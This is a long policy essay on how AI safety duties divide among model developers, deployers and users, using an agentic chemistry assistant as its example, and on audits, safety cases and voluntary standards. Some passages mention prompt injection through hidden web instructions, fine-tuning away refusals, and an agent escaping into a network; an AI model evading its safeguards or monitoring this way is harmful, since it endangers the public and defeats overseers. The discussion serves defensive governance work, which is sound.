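Suppose the software firm that built a chat assistant on the chemists' model turns the assistant into an agent that searches the literature, keeps the stock list and orders chemicals. A university laboratory subscribes to it. The table divides the work by what each party can see and change.

| Party | What it should do | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
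| Developer | Test the model for dangerous capabilities, maintain refusals and filters, and give notice of new versions | To the firm: the version tested, prohibited uses, known failures, what the safeguards cover, and a contact for incidents |
| Software firm (deployer) | Test the finished assistant with its tools connected, check customers, limit the agent's permissions and keep logs | To the laboratory: what the agent can do, what data it stores and where it tends to fail. To the developer: misuse and faults in the model |
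| Laboratory (user) | Choose the tasks, name the people who approve orders, train staff and keep a way of working without the agent | To the firm: errors, suspicious requests and any change of purpose |
| Chemist (user) | Check quantities and hazards before acting, and keep confidential data out of the chat | To the laboratory: wrong answers and unexpected actions |

Suppose the developer releases a new version that refuses fewer questions about toxic intermediates. The firm can't see what changed in training, and the developer doesn't know that the firm's assistant can place orders with a supplier. With two weeks' notice, the firm can rerun its tests on the new version before switching.

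Users also have to report problems to deployers, and deployers to developers. If a chemist notices that the assistant recommends ten times the safe quantity of a reagent, the firm can check its logs to see whether its own instructions caused the error. If the model caused it, other products probably have the same problem, and only the developer can warn all the companies that use the model.

Nobody has fully settled who must do what when something goes wrong. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants had stressed that people responding to an incident need to see into deployed systems and know which supplier is responsible for what.

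### Guidance by release and by role

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, bases its advice on the type of model and how the developer releases it. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), the checklist closest to the laboratory's case covers frontier models that customers reach through a restricted interface or a hosting service. The other two cover openly released models and models that a company keeps for its own products.

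A developer keeps power over its customers only while it hosts the model, so the checklist for open models relies on cooperation along the value chain, meaning all the organisations between the original developer and the final user. However, the guidance is dated. In August 2026, the latest entry on the organisation's page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, was from November 2024, before many companies had begun to give agents access to their systems.

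Japan's guidelines divide the advice by role instead. *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business* (Minoda, 2026) explains that they start with principles for everyone, followed by separate parts for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. A laboratory that only buys AI can go straight to the part for business users, while someone who uses a chatbot at home is in none of the three groups. The appendices give practical examples. Two ministries released the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026). The guidelines carry no penalties, but the law firm Kitahama Partners considers them increasingly a de facto standard in Japan.

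The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most detailed advice for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By 20 May, IMDA had published version 1.5, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies, and it last updated the framework on 5 June. The revision took four months, far less than a standards committee would need, but no national bodies had to agree to the text.

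The same organisation has different names in these documents, which can cause trouble in international contracts.

| In the example | EU law | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI developer | Model developer |
| Software firm | Downstream provider | AI provider | System provider or app developer |
| University laboratory | Deployer | AI business user | Deployer |

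If a contract says that "the deployer" checks every order, the firm and the laboratory may each believe that the other has accepted the job. A contract should name the organisation responsible for each task.

The United States has less to offer deployers so far. NIST is writing a profile that applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) reports one recommendation that the relevant teams should understand which business results depend on AI and be able to respond to its errors. For the laboratory, that means knowing which experiments would stop or go wrong if the stock list were false.

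NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025. In May 2026, one of its managers expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), but NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST also plans "overlays", sets of security controls for particular kinds of AI system. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December. The vocabulary is also intended for people who deploy AI. It would help the firm and the developer describe an attack in the same terms, but it doesn't assign either of them a duty.

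### What EU law makes developers disclose

In the EU, part of the handover is compulsory. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is for, the systems it can go into and the acceptable use policy;
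- the release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it.

Developers may protect trade secrets. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

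The minimum list doesn't mention the results of dangerous-capability tests. For models with systemic risk, those belong in a separate technical file that the Commission's AI Office can request. The software firm therefore might not learn that testers couldn't rule out help with nerve agents. It could argue that a good understanding of "capabilities and limitations" includes such a finding, but a standard should settle whether it does. A deployer that connects a model to a chemical supplier needs at least a summary of the chemistry results, though not the test questions.

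### When a customer becomes a developer

The firm might train the model further on chemistry papers. If it changes the model enough, it should take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, they treat the firm as the provider of the modified model if its training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its documentation duties then cover only the modification.

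A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. If the chemists' model has 200 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the original training took

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

A third of that is 8 × 10^24 operations. If the firm trains the model on a billion tokens of chemistry, it uses 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.005 per cent of the original amount. To reach the limit, it would need about 6.7 trillion tokens.

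If the firm does not know how much computation the developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The firm is well below both.

This test spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for the makers of large models, but it is a poor measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to their small filtered models. Training the chemists' model on the same amount of text would take 3.6 × 10^20 operations, about 1/22,000 of the limit. Removing refusals can take even less computation. The Commission calls the fraction indicative, so it could consider other factors, but a company far below the limit will probably assume it has nothing to do.

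A technical standard could fill the gap by separately requiring repeat tests of refusals and filters after any further training, however small. The developer could run them if the training takes place on its own machines. For a downloaded model, the firm would have to be responsible for the tests. It may lack the hazardous test questions, in which case a public evaluator could run the tests for it.

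### Permissions and approvals

The laboratory's most important decisions are what the agent can access and when it must stop and ask. IMDA advises organisations to consider how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The potential harm is greater if the agent can access sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions. An error is more likely if the agent has more freedom to choose its own steps or is exposed to outside material, such as web pages that may contain hidden instructions.

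Reading the stock list is therefore a small risk compared with ordering a toxic precursor. The laboratory could let the agent read everything in the catalogue, reorder common solvents up to €200 and draft any other order for a person to send. It should enforce these limits in the purchasing system rather than rely on an instruction not to order precursors, because an attacker may get around the instruction and the agent may lose track of it during a long task. IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, so that the logs show whether a person or an agent acted. It further recommends that no user be able to give an agent more authority than the user has, so that a student who can't buy precursors can't get them by asking the agent.

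IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and letting users add limits of their own. Dayos, a company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests, sorted them by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic:

- The agent handles about 60 per cent alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
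- For 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

Too many requests for approval make each one less useful. Someone who has approved 200 correct orders will probably read the next one less carefully, a habit known as automation bias. IMDA recommends keeping requests short, stating the risk in each, and tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer. A laboratory could go further and plant some orders that should be refused. If the approver rejects all 20 planted orders, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such orders (the 95 per cent upper bound), so the laboratory would have to keep planting them.

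The laboratory also depends on the firm for anything it can't inspect. Their contract should cover security, performance and data protection, and the laboratory should ask for logs of the agent's actions and access keys that work only for specific functions. If the firm can't provide these, IMDA advises considering another supplier or a narrower use. The pharmaceutical company MSD takes the narrower approach and by default confines agents from outside suppliers to those suppliers' own products. This is somewhat less convenient, but it limits how far an error or attack can spread.

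### Advice to individuals

Individuals should find out whether they are dealing with an agent, check anything important against another source, and know whom to tell when the agent fails. IMDA wants organisations to give clear information to people who only talk to an agent, and both information and training to those who use one in their work. That training should preserve the skills the agent replaces. If nobody in a laboratory can plan a synthesis without an agent, the staff cannot spot a bad plan or keep working when the service is down.

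A draft NIST guide from August on using AI for security assessments makes users responsible for checking the inputs, assumptions and outputs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. It also calls for qualified staff to review the results before an organisation relies on them. Telling a first-year student to be careful doesn't replace this review, because the student may check an answer conscientiously and still miss a fatal quantity that a qualified reviewer would recognise.

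Advice is even less effective against misuse, because a person who wants to make a poison will ignore it. Limits on permissions still work against that person, as long as someone else controls the limits.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from companies describing their own practices. Besides Dayos and MSD, IMDA's case studies include the bank OCBC, whose agents draft reports on customers' wealth for people to approve, and the software company Workday, which tells its staff which decisions its hiring agents can't make. These examples show that organisations can follow the advice at a reasonable cost. Dayos, for instance, retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences.

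It doesn't report how many tickets the agent got wrong or how often the audits found a mistake. The companies in the framework are also likely to be more careful than average, since they volunteered to share their experience with a government agency. The Japanese lawyers' remark about a de facto standard is an informed impression, not based on a count of companies.

Ordinary records would provide more useful evidence. A survey could ask a random sample of organisations how many of their AI agents can change data or spend money, how many have a named owner, and what share of approvals took less than five seconds. The last figure would be hard to improve without changing how people work.

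### Is safety a property of the model?

The division of duties so far assumes that both the model and its setting matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers and policymakers put too much weight on the model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what.
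2. The model usually can't see this. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password, can look like an ordinary business message, with the harmful part in a link that the attacker adds later.
3. A model that refuses such requests will therefore obstruct honest users, while attackers disguise what they want.
4. Defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

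They would still have red teams test models, but mainly to warn defenders of what attackers may soon be able to do.

The argument is strong for phishing. An email company handles millions of messages, sees the links and can update its filter after each failure. A standard that made the chemists' model refuse to write persuasive emails would achieve much less. For the same reason, a deployer should test the finished product, since even capability depends partly on tools such as a search engine.

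Some capabilities, however, are dangerous in almost any setting. Few people outside a small number of authorised laboratories need a complete, working plan for making a nerve agent. There are barriers outside the model, such as suppliers' checks on who buys certain chemicals, but a single failure could kill many people, and no later correction could undo that harm.

Relying on deployers also lets an attacker choose which deployer's product to use. If 500 companies build products on the model and 99 per cent of them check their customers properly, the attacker can use any of the five that don't. Safeguards in the model, or in the developer's own service, cover all 500. But as with bans, they protect less if the attacker can switch to a comparable model that lacks them.

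The disagreement is about how well the barriers outside the model work, which differs by type of harm. Where defenders see many attempts and can recover from mistakes, as with spam and most fraud, standards should apply mainly to deployers and the services that attackers target. For a short list of capabilities where one successful attempt could be catastrophic, standards should apply to the developer first. In those cases, deployers should not be able to switch off the developer's safeguards for ordinary customers, and someone other than the firm that profits from the subscription should run the identity checks that give approved laboratories access.

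## Checking compliance, and whether voluntary standards change conduct

Suppose the developer of the chemists' model has promised to run its chemistry filter for every customer and to repeat its capability tests every three months. A large customer complains about refusals, an engineer switches the filter off for that account, and nobody switches it back on. The developer has now broken its promise, although the managers who made it may not know. Whether anyone finds out depends on how much outsiders can see.

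### Published statements

The weakest form of checking is to read what the developer publishes, such as its safety framework and the report it issues with each model. A reader might notice that a developer who promised four rounds of tests a year has reported only two. But if the developer left out a safety filter for a trusted customer, the reader could not discover it, because the omission leaves no public trace. Vague wording makes checking harder still, since a developer who promised only "appropriate" safeguards could say that the customer didn't need the filter.

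Statements deserve more trust where the law punishes false ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A manager who asked the engineers about the filter and got a wrong answer would probably be exempt, so the rule is better at deterring lies than at uncovering mistakes.

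### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers and assesses their risks, including the consequences for individuals and society. It then chooses controls from an annex, explains why it left any out, and corrects failures that its internal audits find. An outside certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

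In the example, the certification body would look for a procedure for changing filters, with a named person who approves each change. It might also find the engineer's change, but only by chance. If the developer made 400 filter changes in the year and the body's auditor checked 20, the chance of picking the engineer's would be 5 per cent. If ten changes were unapproved, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40 per cent. Sampling is much better at detecting a habit of ignoring the procedure than a single dangerous lapse.

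Even a perfect audit would not establish that the model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on hazardous answers and doesn't require a test of uplift. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could record that its model might help a poisoner, accept that risk under its own procedure, and keep the certificate. A certificate can cover only one product or department, so a customer who relies on it should check its scope.

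### Safety cases

A safety case focuses on the model itself. It is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The developer might claim, for instance, that the hosted service gives novices no significant help in making a toxic agent. British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that connects each claim to its supporting claims and evidence.

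For the chemists' model, the main claim might depend on five others: the tests measured the model's full ability, the filter stops nearly all harmful requests, the filter runs on all traffic, bans take effect quickly, and nobody has stolen the weights. Writing these down lets a reviewer see that the argument fails if the filter is off for one account. It also shows how doubts accumulate, since a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each claim, and considers them independent, should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true.

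The reviewer still sees mainly the evidence that the developer selected. If nobody checks the server logs, for example, the claim that "the filter runs on all traffic" remains unverified. Safety engineers call safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made "paper safety". In one example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

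Feakins and colleagues think that current work on safety cases for frontier models may fail in a similar way. They say developers tend to build the argument around a finished model and call it safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker would start the case at the design stage and keep revising it until the aircraft is retired. By that standard, the case for the chemists' model should cover the decision about which chemistry texts to remove before training, and someone should have to reopen the case whenever an engineer changes the filter. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published sketch of a safety case that supports a claim of no cyberattack risk with test results, without an argument for why those tests are enough.

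Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is plausible, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has little reason to look for signs that it isn't. One proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which someone else argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. A simpler precaution is to give a reviewer time and access to test the most important claims, which turns the review into an audit.

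### Audits with access to models and staff

An auditor who can examine the model, the logs and the staff could find the missing filter by searching the logs for traffic that bypassed it, sending prohibited questions through different customers' accounts, or asking the engineers which exceptions they had made. None of this works if the contract excludes customer accounts or the auditor doesn't know what to look for. An audit also covers only a period that has already ended. If the engineer switches the filter off the day after the auditor leaves, the mistake may last until the next visit.

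In 2026, two states and the White House each adopted arrangements for such audits.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only if another law requires one | No, it is a voluntary promise with no stated frequency |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports | Compliance with state requirements, or a more demanding safety standard | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
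| Independence | No financial interest between the parties, and no payment that depends on the result | No impairing interests, and no job negotiations during the audit | The auditor must be "independent", which the text doesn't define |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A register of auditors | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones | Removal of the auditor from the register and referral to the Attorney General | None |

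Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers had clarified the auditors' qualifications and trade-secret protections partly in response to Anthropic and the state's emergency agency.

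The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the work, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. A certificate normally reveals far less. But the law requires the developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, and to comply with that description, without specifying how strong the safeguards must be.

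This gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to filter every customer's traffic violates the law if it makes one exception, while one that promises to "consider appropriate filtering" probably doesn't. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Developers may therefore care more about avoiding embarrassment than avoiding the fine, and the risk of embarrassment is greater with a precise framework.

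Auditors and developers may also disagree about access. The law entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it doesn't expressly mention interviews or test access to a model. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these limits are sensible, since hazardous test results on an auditor's laptop would be a target for theft. The developer may also redact the report before it goes to the state, so officials may have to trust the auditor on the most sensitive findings.

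California has so far focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 governs how outside organisations can verify compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before SB 813 passed, describes a new commission that would write a minimum standard for checking compliance with California law and an advanced standard for identifying systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would also set criteria for designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations".

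Neither law seems to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. According to a California State Senate analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that another state statute requires. If that definition survived, the rules will affect few frontier audits until California passes a law like the one in Illinois. Still, it is reasonable to prepare auditors before requiring audits. Illinois has required an audit that hardly any firms have experience performing, and has allowed until 2028 for such firms to emerge.

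President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including a statement that as the technology evolves "it may make sense to codify these steps".

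The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will decide how auditors should judge them. These meetings could also bring legal trouble, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Meeting through a recognised standards body would be legally safer, but it would bring the delays that Europe has experienced.

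### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all of these arrangements, the developer pays the auditor or is free to do so. The developer can also usually choose the auditor, so a strict firm may lose a client to a lenient one. This risk is greater in a small market, where an auditing firm that specialises in frontier models and has three clients of similar size could lose a third of its income over one harsh report.

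Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord's main gap is that it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. She describes a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then reports favourably. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before starting, to state what they left out, and to submit to quality checks by others. Her own firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her example is still a good one, and the Accord does nothing to prevent such an arrangement.

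The state laws address some of these conflicts. In Illinois, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. According to the digest of AB 1405 published by CalMatters, California bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with the audited company while they take part in the audit, and from retaliating against whistleblowers on their own staff. An auditor could apparently still take such a job a month after the audit. Banning fees that depend on the findings also does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to please the company in the hope of being hired again the next year.

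An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with the regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy.

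Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the trial can't show whether the assignment, the fixed fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus caused most of the improvement.

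A frontier regime could copy much of this. Illinois already charges large frontier developers their share of the cost of administering its law. The state could collect audit fees the same way, assign an auditor from a register like California's, and hire a second firm to repeat part of the work. The second firm would need something measurable to check. It could search the same logs for unfiltered traffic or ask the model the same questions, but it couldn't measure again whether a framework is "appropriate".

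The harder problem is finding qualified people. Random assignment works when many firms can do the job, but few outsiders have run dangerous-capability tests on a frontier model. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, many of whom have worked for the developers or may want to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to verify what companies report. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. This shows how quickly the companies can hire the people who might otherwise check them, though it casts no doubt on the report's conclusion.

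Excluding everyone with past links to developers would leave too few competent auditors. A mixed team is a workable compromise. Technical specialists could test the model, while assurance professionals, who know how to trace a record and withstand a client's objections, control the scope and sign the report. A waiting period of perhaps a year before the lead auditor could join the audited company would be a much lighter restriction than that exclusion.

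### Have AI companies kept their promises?

Whether companies need this much checking depends partly on how they behave without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

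The companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

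These scores are less damning than they look, because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience and from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It is more telling that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. The gap between that company and the median was widest in governance, where it would score 75 per cent and the median was 20. Immature science can't excuse the seven companies that scored zero on internal audit, since involving internal auditors, like appointing a senior risk officer, needs no scientific breakthrough.

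The scoring covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct. They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

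A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and security is the area where companies have the best reasons to say little. Model weights are also valuable, so developers have a motive to protect them from theft whatever they promised. Some of the 11 may have had strong defences. But outsiders have no grounds for confidence in a promise they can't check, and an auditor could have given them some assurance without publishing the details.

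A company can drop a precise voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

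Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new version therefore separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds published roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine.

Anthropic's argument about the effects of pausing alone may well be right. But it applied just as much when the company made the pledge, and such a pledge is valuable only if the company keeps it when that becomes difficult. The argument also implies that voluntary commitments can't support the most burdensome safeguards, since any competitor can make them pointless by declining to join. People who accept Anthropic's reasoning have a strong argument for a rule that binds every frontier developer at once.

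Anthropic had received the highest score for its framework less than three months earlier. The framework's quality did not keep the company from withdrawing the pledge, and no outsider had the power to object beforehand. The withdrawal was at least public, whereas a company that quietly ignored the same pledge might have escaped notice.

### Evidence from chemical plants and factories

Frontier developers are too few and too new for a good statistical study of whether voluntary standards work. Researchers have had far more data on the chemical industry. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on preventing pollution and accidents, but in its early years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties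 for members who ignored the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, allowing for size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme had also attracted companies with relatively high emissions, which could benefit from its reputation without changing much.

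Such a comparison can mislead if the companies that joined would have developed differently anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They weighted emissions by toxicity and statistically compared members' plants with equivalent non-members' plants. They estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so members were roughly four years behind.

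By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic smoke. The codes may have helped companies only with changes that were already in their interest.

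ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a more favourable record in at least one large study. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it certifies procedures, and it sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) followed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions, compliance record and choice to seek certification.

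The "weak sword" in the title is the outside audit. ISO 14001 requires one but doesn't require the facility to publish the findings. Responsible Care had no such audit during most of the years in these studies, and the association made outside certification a condition of membership only later. The contrast suggests that even a modest check helps, but doesn't prove it, because the programmes also differed in other ways. Ford and General Motors, for example, told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, so a factory that lost its certificate could lose an important customer.

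### Whether the same conditions hold for frontier developers

Outside checking is the condition most likely to be met. Illinois will require it, and the six companies that signed the Accord have promised it. The Illinois audit could be more thorough than an ISO 14001 audit because the developer must publish at least part of the report. An audit under the Accord could be more or less thorough, since each company can choose its auditor and agree the scope with it.

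Whether a developer would lose much by failing is less certain. The largest Illinois fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. Customers could have more influence, as the car makers did, but a bank buying a chat assistant will worry first about its own data. It has little reason to pay more to keep a stranger from using the same model to make a poison. Like toxic smoke, and unlike an explosion at the plant, such misuse mainly harms outsiders, and Responsible Care did badly on toxic smoke. Voluntary standards may do better at preventing the theft of a developer's weights or an agent's escape into its network, because the developer has stronger selfish reasons to prevent these.

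The facilities in the ISO 14001 study were also subject to legal limits on emissions, which inspectors could enforce, so certification may have helped managers obey existing rules. In the United States, frontier model developers have far fewer legal duties that a management standard could help them meet. SB 53, California's frontier law, allows penalties against a company that violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's AI Act imposes firmer legal duties, so the favourable ISO 14001 result is a better guide there.

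The studies of pollution under Responsible Care relied on a public inventory of toxic releases, which plants had to report every year. Researchers could see that members were doing badly even though the association described the programme as a success. Nothing comparable exists for frontier models. Illinois will publish reports on safety incidents from January 2029, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so nobody will be able to compare a company that follows a standard with one that doesn't.

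A dozen companies would still be too few for the methods used on 3,000 plants, even with named figures, but the figures could show whether each company improves over time. Developers could report the same few numbers every quarter, such as the share of traffic that ran without a required filter and the time between a harmful answer and a ban. An auditor could recheck a random sample. In the example, the first number would have shown in the summer that a filter had been off since the spring.

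## Turning a voluntary standard into a legal duty

Suppose a recognised body publishes a standard for testing chemical uplift. It requires developers to repeat the tests every three months and to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. The developer of the chemists' model adopts the standard, completes two rounds and then stops because the tests are expensive. If the standard is voluntary, the developer has broken no law unless it keeps telling customers that it complies. Legislatures, regulators, courts and public buyers have five main ways to make compliance a legal duty.

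### Five legal routes

| Route | What the law does with the standard | Position of the developer that stopped testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Treats a company that follows the standard as meeting a broader legal duty, unless a regulator proves otherwise | It loses the presumption and has to show by other means that it meets the duty. | A weak standard protects everyone who follows it. |
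| Incorporation by reference | Makes the standard's requirements binding by naming it in a rule | It has broken the rule and faces a penalty. | The rule often names one edition, which goes out of date. |
| Defence against liability | Protects a company that followed the standard from some lawsuits or penalties | It can't use the defence if someone sues. | A company that doesn't expect a lawsuit has little reason to comply. |
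| Evidence of reasonable care | Lets a court compare the company's conduct with the standard | A victim can cite the missed tests as a sign of negligence. | The court acts only after the harm. |
| Public contracts | Makes compliance a condition of selling to the government | It has broken the contract and may lose the customer. | The condition binds only companies that want the contract. |

When a US federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it has to name a specific edition, and later editions don't count until the agency amends its rule. In the early 1970s, the newly created Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted many industry standards from the 1960s, and some stayed in its rules for decades. An old rule about ladders may still prevent falls, but an uplift test is nearly worthless once its questions have leaked. Incorporation therefore suits stable duties, such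 as keeping test records, better than it suits test methods.

A defence against liability can be tied to a standard and change with it. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When NIST revises the framework, companies have a year to catch up. Texas's AI law protects some companies that find their own violations through an internal review, provided they substantially comply with a recognised framework, such as the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI. If NIST strengthens these documents, companies in both states must do more to qualify for protection, without a new statute. The drawback is that if a standard is poor, victims may lose their case against a company that followed it.

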